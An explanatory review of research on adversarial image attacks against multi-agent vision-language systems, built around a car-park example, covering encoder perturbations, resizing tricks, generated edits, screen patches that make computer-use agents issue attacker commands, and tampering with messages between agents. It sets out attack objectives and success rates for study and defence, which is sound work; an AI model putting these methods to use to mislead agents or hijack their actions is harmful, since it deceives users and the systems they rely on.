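# How adversarial images affect multi-agent vision-language systems

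## What is a multi-agent vision-language system, and what can an attacker alter?

A multi-agent vision-language system is a group of AI agents that work together on a task involving images. Some agents look at an image and describe it, while others plan, check or decide, often from the descriptions alone. Developers have built such systems to read documents, navigate websites and analyse medical images (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*).

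Multi-agent vision-language systems are usually built from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. According to *Dual Latent Memory for Visual Multi-agent System* (2026), a VLM first encodes the image into visual tokens, numerical units that its language part handles much like words, and then generates its output piece by piece based on those tokens and the instructions. A VLM used this way answers once and stops. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a loop in which the agent observes something, reasons about a goal, picks an action and interprets the result.

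A perception tool only turns an image into something other agents can use, such as a caption, recognised text, boxes around objects or a depth map. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "delegated perception" for systems in which a text-only language model calls these tools and reads their output. This is the oldest design in the survey. Newer designs either feed the output of a separate image encoder into the language model (late fusion) or use a single model to process image patches and words together (early fusion). The survey's main criticism of delegated perception is that translating an image into text loses information. This is also a problem during an attack, because an agent that receives only a caption can't check it against the image.

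A message is anything one agent passes to another, usually text, though it can also be an image or internal model features. The root agent collects the other agents' outputs and gives the final answer. *EpiCon* (2026) distinguishes communication, which governs how information moves between agents, from memory, which governs what stays available later. Some memory is private to one agent and some is shared by several. *OxyGent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework from the Chinese retailer JD.com, gives developers four scopes for data: the whole application, a group of related conversations, a single request or one component. This choice affects security because a false caption in one component's private data can directly mislead only that component, while every agent can access one in the application-wide store. Zhou and colleagues built their test system on *OxyGent*,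 with a master agent, six specialised sub-agents, 13 tools and both private and shared memory.

### A running example

A photograph shows a bicycle leaning against a wall next to a white van in a car park. A user asks what is next to the van, and five agents handle the question.

A captioner and an object detector are the only agents that receive the photograph. The captioner writes "a bicycle leans against a wall beside a white van", and the detector returns two boxes labelled "van" and "bicycle", with their coordinates. A planner gets the question and both reports, and writes a short plan to find the van's box, find the nearest other box, and name the object in it. A reviewer checks that the plan answers the question and fits the reports. The root agent gathers all this and answers "a bicycle". All five agents can read the question and the two reports in shared memory, and each agent also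 keeps private notes, such as the detector's confidence scores.

Suppose an attacker alters the photograph so that the captioner writes "motorcycle" while the detector still finds a bicycle. The planner may compare the two reports, notice the conflict and ask for another look, and the error dies out. Or the planner may accept the caption, the reviewer may find the plan consistent with it, and the root agent answers "a motorcycle", so the error persists. The error can also grow. If the false caption stays in shared memory and the user next asks whether the vehicle beside the van needs fuel, the system answers yes, which is a second error that the attacker never planted. The central question about the security of these systems is whether a local error dies out, persists or grows on its way to the final answer, and that depends on details such as which agent sees the image itself.

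Mistakes can grow as they pass between agents even without an attacker. In *Visual Multi-Agent System*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe "hallucination snowballing", in which one agent reports something that the image does not show and later agents amplify the mistake. They blame an over-reliance on text to relay visual information, and they found that the models pay less attention to the image in later turns. An attacker who plants a false report may therefore be exploiting a weakness that already exists.

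Agreement between the two perception agents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both read the same file. A single alteration to that file may cause both to report a motorcycle.

### How the agents order their reasoning

The attack experiments use three patterns for organising an agent's work: ReAct, Plan-and-Solve and Reflexion. All three began as methods for text-only language models, so they were not designed to handle altered images.

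*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. An ordinary agent picks its next step from a set of actions *A*, such as running a search or calling a tool. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A step from *A* interacts with the outside world and returns an observation. A step from *L* is a thought, which changes nothing outside but joins the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is everything the model has in view at step *t* and *â*ₜ is the thought. These thoughts form the agent's reasoning trace. In the car park, the agent would think that it needs the object nearest the van, call the detector, read the boxes and think again. A false observation enters the context by the same route as a true one, and the model reads it at every later step. Poor observations also hurt the agent in the original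 experiments. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found that 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

Researchers disagree about why ReAct helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the GPT models it tested did better without interleaving reasoning with actions, and that weaker or irrelevant guidance in the prompt left performance unchanged or improved it. If these results hold more widely, an agent's written thoughts are an unreliable guide to what drives its next action.

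*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce skipped steps by instructing the model to understand the problem and divide it into subtasks, and then to carry them out in order. On a sample of 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-3 gave 46 wrong answers when told only to think step by step, 43 when it planned first, and 39 when the prompt also told it to extract the relevant quantities and check its calculations. Of the original 46 errors, 12 came from missing steps, 7 from miscalculation, and 27 from misunderstanding the problem, which planning does not obviously fix. Likewise, a planner that starts from the mistaken label "motorcycle" can write a sound plan for the wrong object.

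*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent try again after a failed attempt. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a lesson. The lesson goes into memory, which usually holds one to three lessons, and the actor tries again with the lesson in view. The loop ends when the evaluator judges the attempt correct. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, this raised the number that a ReAct agent eventually completed to 130. However, the agent retries only if the evaluator detects a failure. In the simulator, the evaluator flagged a failure when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. The answer "a motorcycle" would not trigger this rule if the agent gave it without repeating itself or exceeding the limit.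 Because the answer is plausible, an evaluator without access to the photograph would also have little basis for rejecting it.

### What the attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input in order to cause an error. Researchers use the term for both faint changes and changes that anyone can see, and results for one kind do not necessarily hold for the other.

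A bounded perturbation keeps every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. Computers commonly store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. If *x*ᵢ is an original value, *x*ᵢ′ the altered one and *ε* the bound, then |*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*. With a bound of 8 steps, written as 8/255 in papers, no value changes by more than about 3% of the brightness scale, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker can change any number of values within this bound, including all 150,528 values in a small image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and can choose the changes to work together. The car park would still look much the same to a person.

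A semantic edit changes the visible content of an image, including any text in it. The attacker might replace the bicycle with a motorcycle, or add a wall sign that reads "motorcycle parking". Zhou and colleagues attacked images with semantic edits, made with an image-generating model or by overlaying text, so their figures are not direct evidence about bounded perturbations. Semantic edits make it less clear what counts as an error. If the edited file shows a motorcycle, a captioner that writes "motorcycle" has described its input correctly, and the answer is wrong only about the original scene. With a bounded perturbation, the bicycle is still visible and the captioner has misread the image. The sign is an intermediate case, because the words are in the picture but the captioner is wrong to treat them as a fact about the vehicle.

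The attacker can also alter the text that comes with the photograph instead of the photograph itself. A reworded question that assumes there is a motorcycle may mislead the planner in the same way as a false caption, and an attacker who alters both image and question can make them support each other. Text inside the system includes messages between agents, the contents of memory and reasoning traces. An attacker who can write to these doesn't need to fool a perception tool, but someone who sends a photograph normally lacks that access.

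### What the attacker knows

White-box attackers know a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output and adjust the image accordingly. Black-box attackers see only what the model returns. They can send many variants of an image and watch the outputs, or they can build the attack on another model they control and try it on the target. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one used to build it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), covers white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

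A multi-agent system can fit more than one of these categories, because its parts can come from different suppliers. The captioner in the car park might be a model that anyone can download, while the root agent runs on a company's servers. The attacker then has white-box access to the component that reads the photograph and black-box access to the one that answers. Fooling the captioner may be enough if the other agents pass on its report. An experiment that grants white-box access to every component tests a much stronger attacker, so its success rates may overstate what an attacker with only partial access could achieve.

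### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

VLMs also misdescribe unaltered photographs. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, classifies an agent's own perception failures as endogenous threats, adversarial examples as exogenous threats, and the spread of malicious information between agents as an interaction threat. These categories are hard to tell apart in a running system, because the planner receives only the word "motorcycle", with no indication of whether an attacker or a patch of glare produced it.

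An experimenter, unlike the planner, can run the same question with the original photograph. This comparison underlies the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the attack succeeds. Zhou and colleagues count only cases that the system solves without an attack. If *S* is the set of those cases and *A* is the subset in which the attack then succeeds, ASR = |*A*| / |*S*|. The restriction matters because their system answered only 59% to 61% of the questions correctly without an attack.

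Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with clean photographs. Altered photographs turn 30 of those 60 answers wrong, and the 40 answers that were already wrong stay wrong. By the definition above, the ASR is 50%. A study that divided the same 30 cases by all 100 questions would report 30%, and one that counted every wrong answer under attack would report 70%. Studies also differ in what they count as success, with some accepting any wrong answer and others only the one the attacker chose. If the correct answer is "a bicycle" and the system answers "a skateboard", the second kind of study would count a success only if the attacker had chosen "a skateboard".

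Even the clean run is an imperfect control. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so a system may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time with the same unaltered photograph. Zhou and colleagues try to account for this by counting failures from hallucination separately from successful attacks. That is sensible in principle, but both can produce the same wrong answer. Repeating the clean run would show more directly how many failures are due to chance.

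## How does an altered image become a false report?

A VLM generates its text from visual tokens. If an attacker's changes to the pixels shift these tokens towards those of a different picture, the model may describe that picture instead.

### From pixels to text

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, trace an image's path through Qwen3-VL, a VLM that anyone can download. The model cuts the image into square patches. Its vision encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. A merger then combines each two-by-two block of patches into a visual token that the language model can read. An image of 896 by 512 pixels gives 1,792 patches and 448 token positions, each covering a fixed square of 32 by 32 pixels. Qwen3-VL computes four tokens for each position. One enters at the start of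 the language model, and the other three join its early layers. The language model receives only these tokens from the image.

The bicycle in the car park might occupy 40 of the 448 positions. To make the caption mention a motorcycle, an attacker mainly needs to change the tokens at those positions. Vision encoders usually mix information between patches, so the attacker may be able to do this by changing pixels anywhere in the photograph.

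Faint changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose one number in an embedding were a weighted sum of the pixel values, Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. An attacker who raises each value by *ε* where its weight is positive and lowers it by *ε* where the weight is negative shifts the sum by *ε*Σ|*w*ᵢ|. This shift grows with the number of values, and an RGB image of 896 by 512 pixels has about 1.4 million. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out. Real encoders are more complicated, so the attacker has to keep recalculating whether to raise or lower each value as the image changes.

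### The objective of an encoder attack

A targeted encoder attack starts from two images, the original *x* and a target image *x*ₜ that shows what the attacker wants the model to report. The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* that solves

minimise *D*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*x*ₜ)) subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*,

where *f* gives the model's internal representation of an image and *D* measures how far apart two representations are. At each round, the attacker calculates how every pixel value affects *D*, moves the values slightly in the direction that reduces it, and cuts back any change that exceeds the bound. This requires white-box access to the encoder. An untargeted attack needs no target image: the attacker maximises the distance from *f*(*x*) instead, and accepts whatever wrong description results.

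Attackers can also adjust the pixels until the model gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. Zhang and colleagues compared this text-based attack with an attack on the encoder. The text-based attack did well on the question it was built for, but it usually failed when they asked for a free description, and the model's output often still indicated that the original object was there. This matters in a pipeline because someone who submits a photograph usually doesn't know the captioner's instructions, and an encoder attack doesn't depend on them.

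### How often encoder attacks succeed

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attack only the encoder. Their *D* is the mean squared difference between the two images' embeddings. They took 1,000 random pairs of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and asked four downloadable VLMs for a one-sentence description of each altered image. A separate language model judged whether the description matched the target. In one example, a model described a military tank as an ambulance.

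Targeted attack success varied widely between models. Granite-Vision gave the target description in 41% to 47% of cases, FastVLM in 26% to 30%, Qwen2.5-VL in 9% to 25%, and Phi-3.5-Vision in about 2%. Untargeted attacks succeeded in at least 93% of cases on every model. Zini and colleagues do not report how often random noise of the same strength would also change the description enough to be judged a success, so the untargeted figure lacks a useful control.

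This study limits changes to each pixel value to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be about 13, 26 and 51 steps out of 255. These limits are loose. At the largest, a pixel value can change by a fifth of the brightness range, and people would often notice that.

Attacking a model through its encoder takes little computation. Depending on the model, the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Zini and colleagues note that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the small version they attacked. An attacker might therefore prepare an image on the small model and use it against the large one, but the researchers did not test this.

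Zhang and colleagues work with much tighter bounds. They match the tokens of the altered image to those of the target image position by position, after the merger, rather than comparing whole embeddings. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They tested 469 pairs of everyday photographs and asked each model several questions, each in a new conversation. They counted an attack as a complete replacement only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the original object was.

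| Bound | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen3-VL, confirms target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL, confirms target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

Video was even easier to attack. Changes of a single step out of 255 achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of 128 pairs of clips. The clips came from a different collection than the still images, so the comparison is imperfect.

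Both studies attacked a version of Qwen2.5-VL, with very different results. Zini and colleagues reached a 9% success rate with a bound of about 13/255, while Zhang and colleagues reached 66% with a bound of 8/255 on what looks like a harder test. The studies used different model sizes, photographs and judges, but the most likely explanation is that Zini and colleagues' attack is weaker. Zhang and colleagues' attack ran for ten times as many rounds and matched the images in finer detail. Zini and colleagues' own results also support this explanation. Any change allowed by a bound of 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20, so a perfect attacker would do at least as well with the larger bound, yet success on Phi-3.5-Vision fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. Zini and colleagues call that model highly robust, but it is at least as plausible that their method failed to find attacks that exist, especially as the untargeted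 version worked on the same model 93% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues raised the rate of complete replacement at 4/255 from 38.2% to 50.1% by matching only the three sets of tokens that join the language model's early layers. But their attack made too little progress on an older model, LLaVA-1.5, for them to report any result. They used one language model to score every answer and didn't check its judgements against people's.

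### Attacks through resizing, generated edits and patches

Most systems shrink large images before a model processes them, and attackers can exploit this. If software reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel in every sixteen, an attacker can place hidden content in the pixels that will be kept. The reduced copy consists only of those pixels, which are scattered among fifteen times as many ordinary ones in the full-size image.

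Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, combine this idea with trial and error. They send an altered image to the model, score the response and how visible the change is, then adjust the image and try again. This requires only black-box access. They report success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a set of 20 images. The success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across three common ways of shrinking an image.

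In their abstract, Zeeshan and Satti report a success rate of 84.5%, a comparison with a non-adaptive attack and a loss of over 45% in the accuracy of multi-step decisions, but the body of the paper contains no results for the last two. They also report no control in which the model receives the same altered image at full size, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from resizing. They call the changes imperceptible, although the average distances they report correspond to roughly 18 to 22 steps out of 255 per pixel value.

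*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) uses semantic edits to make an agent choose the attacker's image from several, such as product images in an online shop. The attacker uses an image generator to redraw the image so that its embedding moves closer to that of an appealing phrase such as "premium quality". The objective combines a term for this with two others, which keep the new image visually similar to the old one and preserve details that identify the object. The embeddings come from CLIP, a public model that places images and text in the same space, so the attacker does not need the parameters of the agent's own model.

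Kang and colleagues report 100% success on three VLMs, but they count an attack as successful if the agent picks the altered image from four candidates in more than a quarter of trials, which means more often than chance. Success remained high when they raised this threshold. The attack changes which image the agent prefers and need not produce a false description. In the car park, it would matter if the user asked the system to choose the best of four photographs, but much less if the user asked what is next to the van.

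*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. The attacker makes small, bounded changes to the pixels in one region of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post or part of the desktop background. This malicious image patch takes up about a seventh of the screenshot. The attacker adjusts its pixels until the VLM writes a complete series of commands, which the agent's software then carries out. One version exhausted the computer's memory and another opened an explicit website. An earlier attack on a web agent targeted its captioner instead, steering the agent with a misleading description.

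Aichberger and colleagues first built a patch for a single request and screenshot. It worked every time on that pair but never on a new screenshot. They then built patches using 12 requests and 12 screenshots. These worked on new requests and new screenshots every time when the model always output its most likely next word, and 75% to 90% of the time when its output was more random.

### Cropping, compression and a change of model

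None of these five studies measures attack success after cropping or compression. This is a serious gap, because websites and messaging services often crop and compress uploaded photographs.

| Attack | Resizing | Cropping and compression | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zini and colleagues, encoder | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, visual tokens | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
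| Zeeshan and Satti, hidden content | 86% to 92% across three methods | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kang and colleagues, generated edits | Not tested | Not tested, but survived added noise | Worked on three models, with checks against the attacked model |
| Aichberger and colleagues, screen patches | Built into the attack | Suggested as defences, not tested | Failed on a model outside the set used to build it |

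Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how much it takes to change what a model perceives, not to carry out an attack that would work in the field. They saved their images losslessly, at exactly the size the model expects. A perturbation of four steps could easily disappear when a website compresses the file, and an attacker who wanted it to survive would probably need a larger bound.

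Changing the model is the hardest test in the table. Aichberger and colleagues built one patch for three models from the Llama 3.2 family. It worked on each of them more than 90% of the time but failed on a fourth model from the same family. *TRAP*'s 100% figure doesn't show that an image prepared for one model works on another, because its published procedure tries each candidate image on the model under attack and stops once the image passes the success threshold. The conference slides by Kang and colleagues add GPT-4o and two other models to the list, but give no separate figures for them.

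For the car park system, the evidence is strongest when the attacker knows exactly which captioner the developer uses and the photograph reaches the captioner unchanged.

### What the planner receives

Suppose the attack works and the captioner writes "a motorcycle leans against a wall beside a white van". The planner receives this sentence but not the pixel pattern that caused the error. The sentence has no strange characters or suspicious instructions for a text filter to catch.

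If a captioner gives an altered photograph the same caption as an unaltered photograph of a motorcycle beside a van, a planner that reads only the question and the caption has the same input in both cases. Even a perfect planner could not tell them apart without more information, such as another agent's report, a second answer from the captioner or the photograph itself.

The model's text can show that an attack only partly succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that 42.4% of images attacked at 4/255 ended up in a mixed state, in which the model confirmed the target but failed to name it as the main object, or still said that the original object was present. In other cases, the model merged the two pictures into one scene, which the researchers call semantic fusion. When they altered a photograph of a dog to resemble one of a cat, the model described the cat lying on the stone steps from the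 dog's photograph.

Semantic fusion could make a false caption more convincing. A caption that puts a motorcycle against the real wall and beside the real van matches most of the detector's report. But the mixed state also gives the planner a chance to catch the error. If the detector reports a bicycle, the planner can query the captioner about whether the photograph contains one, and the captioner may return yes. This works only if the captioner accepts questions and something triggers the query.

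A confidence score might help too, if the captioner passed one on. Zeeshan and Satti found that the model's stated confidence fell by about 0.2 on average after a successful attack. The fall varied so much between cases that a planner that relied on the score alone would miss many attacks.

### Captioner, text reader and detector

The evidence is better for some perception tools than for others. Suppose the developer adds a text reader, which transcribes words in the photograph, alongside the captioner and the detector.

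The encoder studies apply most directly to a captioner that is itself a VLM. Zini and colleagues come closest to testing captioning because they asked for a one-sentence description, whereas the strict score used by Zhang and colleagues excludes that question. Neither study shows how easily a bicycle becomes a motorcycle. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of objects that ranged from very different to closely related, but they don't break down their results by similarity.

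If the attacker adds the "motorcycle parking" sign, a text reader that transcribes it correctly still gives the planner a misleading report. None of the five studies tests a different attack, in which a faint perturbation makes the text reader transcribe words that aren't there. Resizing could also reveal hidden words. If the captioner gets a reduced copy of the photograph and the text reader gets the full-size file, the words could appear only in the captioner's copy, and the two tools would disagree because they had worked from different images.

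An attacker could aim for several kinds of error in the detector's report. A wrong label would change "bicycle" to "motorcycle", matching the false caption. A missing box would make the planner look for the next nearest object, perhaps a bollard on the far side of the van. A shifted box could change which object appears nearest, even if every label stayed correct. In each case, the planner would receive coordinates that look as precise as genuine ones.

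The five studies don't test attacks on detectors either. The nearest evidence comes from Aichberger and colleagues, whose computer-using agent has a separate screen parser that draws boxes around the buttons, text and pictures on the screen and describes them. They designed their patches to leave the parser's output unchanged, since a new box could have spoiled the attack. They checked regularly and never found a new box inside the patch. They also replaced the parser with one that combines a detector and a text reader. The VLM still wrote the attacker's commands in 40% to 98% of cases when it always output the most likely next word.

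A faint change that misleads a VLM can therefore leave a separate tool's report intact. In the car park, this would produce a false caption and a correct "bicycle" box, a conflict that the planner could notice. But testing with a patch designed to leave the parser unaffected reveals little about how easily an attacker could mislead a parser on purpose. If the developer had built the captioner and the detector on the same encoder, one perturbation might also mislead both. This would be a case of common exposure, in which several agents err because each received the same altered input.

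## What happens to a false report as agents pass it on?

In the car park example, the planner, the reviewer and the root agent all work from the captioner's sentence without seeing the photograph. A false caption must get past all three to reach the final answer. If it does, the error has spread by transmission, meaning one agent erred because another agent's output misled it.

### What three checks would catch

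Suppose each of the three agents has a 30% chance of catching the false claim, independently of the others. The claim gets past the planner with probability 0.7, past the planner and the reviewer with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and past all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or about 34%. With ten such agents, it would get past all of them less than 3% of the time. The 30% figure is invented, but the example shows why adding agents might seem to make a system safer.

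The calculation depends heavily on the agents catching false claims independently of one another. If all three catch the same 30% of false claims, the second and third add nothing, and 70% survive. If each catches a different 30%, with no overlap, only 10% survive.

Developers often build several agents from one model and give each a different role, so the agents are likely to find the same claims plausible. Let *q* be the probability that one agent passes on a particular false claim. If three agents are copies of one model, *q* is the same for all three but varies from claim to claim. The share of false claims that survive all three checks is then the average of *q*³, which is never lower than the cube of the average *q*. For example, if half of all false claims have *q* = 0.9 and the other half have *q* = 0.5, the average *q* is 0.7. About 43% of the claims survive, because (0.9³ + 0.5³)/2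 = 0.427, compared with 34% if every claim had *q* = 0.7. An attacker who can choose the claim will also prefer one with a high *q*, such as "motorcycle" rather than "elephant".

Agents that see the same image can also make the same errors. A reviewer that could see the photograph might catch an ordinary captioning mistake, but a perturbation that fooled the captioner would probably also fool a reviewer with the same encoder.

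The calculation also assumes that an agent either catches a claim or passes it on unchanged. Real agents reword claims, add details and draw conclusions from them.

### When the message is text

Yu and colleagues' study of hallucination snowballing provides the most detailed evidence on text messages. The agents received the image as well as text from earlier agents, so later agents could have checked the text against the image. The researchers arranged the agents in a line, in layers, with random links, or in a densely connected "circular" network. All the agents in each system ran on the same model.

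To find out why errors grew, the researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each token when it processes the others. They tested mainly LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small VLM, on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Average attention to the visual tokens fell by 62%, from 0.165 in the first turn to 0.099 in the tenth and 0.063 in the twentieth. Attention to the instructions, which include what earlier agents wrote, rose. Five other models showed the same pattern.

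Yu and colleagues also report falls of 21% in the first layers of the model, 60% in the middle layers and 30% in the last. These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 62% if the three groups cover the whole model, because an average can't fall by a larger percentage than the part that fell most.

Attention is only indirect evidence of what causes the errors. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among its tokens, so the image's share may fall just because there is more text. A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still misread it.

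The researchers therefore tried a more direct test. They identified a small group of visual tokens that receive a peak of attention in the model's middle layers, and set the model's internal values for some of them to zero in those layers. Zeroing a quarter of this group cut accuracy from 85.2% to 52.9%, while zeroing a quarter of a random group cut it only to 78.9%. In normal operation, the share of visual tokens with this peak fell from 1.22% in the first turn to 0.10% in the twentieth. These results suggest that the tokens matter, but zeroing the whole group cut accuracy to 25.3%, well below the 50% that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, so the intervention probably did more than hide visual information.

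Their remedy, ViF, passes these tokens to the next agent along with the text. A small network first combines the tokens with the instructions. The next agent receives them between its own visual tokens and its instructions. ViF also shifts some of that agent's attention back towards visual information.

To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues defined a snowballing score:

HS = (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ / (1 + exp(*D*/2 − *d*ᵢ)),

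where *N* is the number of agents, *h*ᵢ is the severity of a hallucination on a scale from 0 to 100, *d*ᵢ is how far it spreads and *D* is the total distance through the system. GPT-5 judged the severity. The score gives far more weight to errors that travel a long way. If *D* is 10, an error that spreads 8 steps counts about 20 times as much as an equally severe error that spreads 2 steps.

ViF reduced this score by 34% to 40% on average, depending on how the agents were connected. In the circular network, the best of five existing methods for reducing hallucination in a single model cut the score by about 5%, and one raised it by 18%. This supports the researchers' view that improving each agent separately does not stop errors from spreading.

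The effect on answers was much smaller. In the circular network, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. Across eight benchmarks and six small models, average performance improved by 2.4% to 3.8%. ViF made the smallest LLaVA-NeXT model 8% to 13% slower. It also requires further training of the language model itself, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than the relayed tokens.

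Without ViF, performance began to decline at around five turns, and after twenty it was worse than that of a single agent. In the invented calculation, by contrast, every extra agent makes the system safer.

These errors arose without an attacker, and the image was normally sound, so paying more attention to it could help. The researchers also gave agents a partly masked image or the wrong image during turns 2 to 4, and systems with ViF recovered better than those without it. But they did not test images that an attacker had optimised to mislead the model. If an attacker has altered the car park photograph in this way, its visual tokens may already represent a motorcycle. ViF would then pass the planner the same error in the visual tokens as well as in the report.

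### When the message is an image

Captions lose detail, so agents can send each other the images instead. This lets the receiver check the original but also exposes it to any perturbation in the image. An altered image can also change how a model interprets other images that the attacker did not alter.

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that read several images at once. They built universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that an attacker can add to any image. In their scenario, the attacker posts a few altered pictures on a web page and doesn't know or control which other images a model will read with them.

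The attack has five objectives, including one that the researchers call "contagious". It increases the total

Σ *A*ᵢⱼ,

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention that token *i*, from a clean image or the text, pays to token *j*, from an altered image. Because attention determines how much information one token takes from another, a clean image's tokens may pick up misleading information from the altered image. The other objectives make correct answers less likely, push the model's internal states and attention patterns away from their normal values, and make the attack less dependent on the order of the images.

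The main results use two altered images, with a bound of 12/255. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier method. Altering two images instead of one raised the success rate noticeably, but altering more added little. The attack worked best when the altered images came first, probably because tokens in these models can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

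The figures probably overstate the attack's effect. Ishmam and colleagues built the perturbations on Mantis-CLIP and report a 71.9% success rate against it, but 79.4% against Qwen-2.5, which they had not used. An attack usually works best on the model used to build it. One explanation is that the researchers define success as an incorrect output, which could include questions the model would have got wrong without the attack.

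The contagious objective also seems less important than its name suggests. The full attack succeeded 73% of the time on one set of questions, and versions without one or two of the objectives still succeeded 67% to 70% of the time. Much of the effect may therefore come from ordinary disruption of the altered images, without any influence on the clean ones.

*LAMP* tests a single model with several images, so it does not show an error passing between agents, but it is relevant when one agent collects images from others. Suppose the root agent received the altered photograph and a clean one from a second camera. The clean photograph would be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the model might misread it too. The attack is designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one, so the root agent would not necessarily answer "a motorcycle". The altered image also does not copy itself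 into new messages, unlike self-spreading images.

### When the message is a set of internal features

Some agents send each other features, which are the numbers a neural network produces partway through its computation. Features keep more detail than a caption, but a person can't easily read them, so tampering is hard to notice.

Researchers studied this risk in drones and self-driving vehicles before VLM agents became common. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) simulated vehicles that combine their laser scans to detect objects. Each vehicle *i* turns its scan *x*ᵢ into a message *m*ᵢ = *F*(*x*ᵢ), and the receiver computes its detections from all the messages, *Z* = *G*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ). The attacker controls one sender and replaces its message with *m*ᵢ + *δ*, where *δ* is small enough to be hard to notice. Controlling a sender requires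 much more access than submitting a photograph.

The researchers measured average precision, which reflects how many objects the receiver finds and how many of its detections are correct. A single attacker with white-box access did far more damage in small groups than in large ones.

| Vehicles, including the attacker | No attack | Attack, messages averaged | Attack, median used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
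| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

If a receiver takes a simple average of *n* messages, changing one message by *δ* shifts the result by *δ*/*n*, so more honest senders weaken the attack. A median limits the damage further because one extreme value can't move it far, but it slightly reduced precision when there was no attack. Tu and colleagues also trained the receiver on attacked messages, which raised its precision with two vehicles from 7.6 to 83.4, but the developer must anticipate the attack.

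Dilution works only if most senders give accurate reports. With six vehicles, three attackers who coordinated their changes cut precision to 35.1, compared with 51.6 when they acted separately. An altered photograph that misleads several agents in the same way could have a similar effect, even if no attacker controls them.

Attacks on features transfer poorly between models. Two networks trained for the same task can represent a car with entirely different numbers, so a change that causes errors in one may not affect the other. With two vehicles, a perturbation built on a separate model reduced precision only from 82.2 to 81.3. When the attackers first intercepted genuine messages and trained their model to produce similar ones, precision fell to 72.5.

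In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) study which messages an attacker should change. They calculate how strongly each message affects an agent's choice of action, then target the most influential messages, the most vulnerable agent and the best moment to attack. Their method did best in 15 of 30 scenarios, where it improved on earlier attacks by 42% on average. The scenarios were simple games played by agents trained through rewards, and the attacker had white-box access. Some systems performed better under attack, which Standen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were not well trained.

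Neither study tests VLMs. But the visual tokens that ViF passes between agents are also internal features, so the same kinds of tampering could apply to them. Someone who only submits a photograph can alter those tokens only indirectly, through the encoder.

### How the connections between agents matter

Researchers use a communication graph to show who sends messages to whom. Each point is an agent, and each link is a channel. In a chain, messages pass from one agent to the next. A ring is a chain whose last agent is linked to the first. A star has one central agent, a tree branches out from a root, and a mesh has many links between agents.

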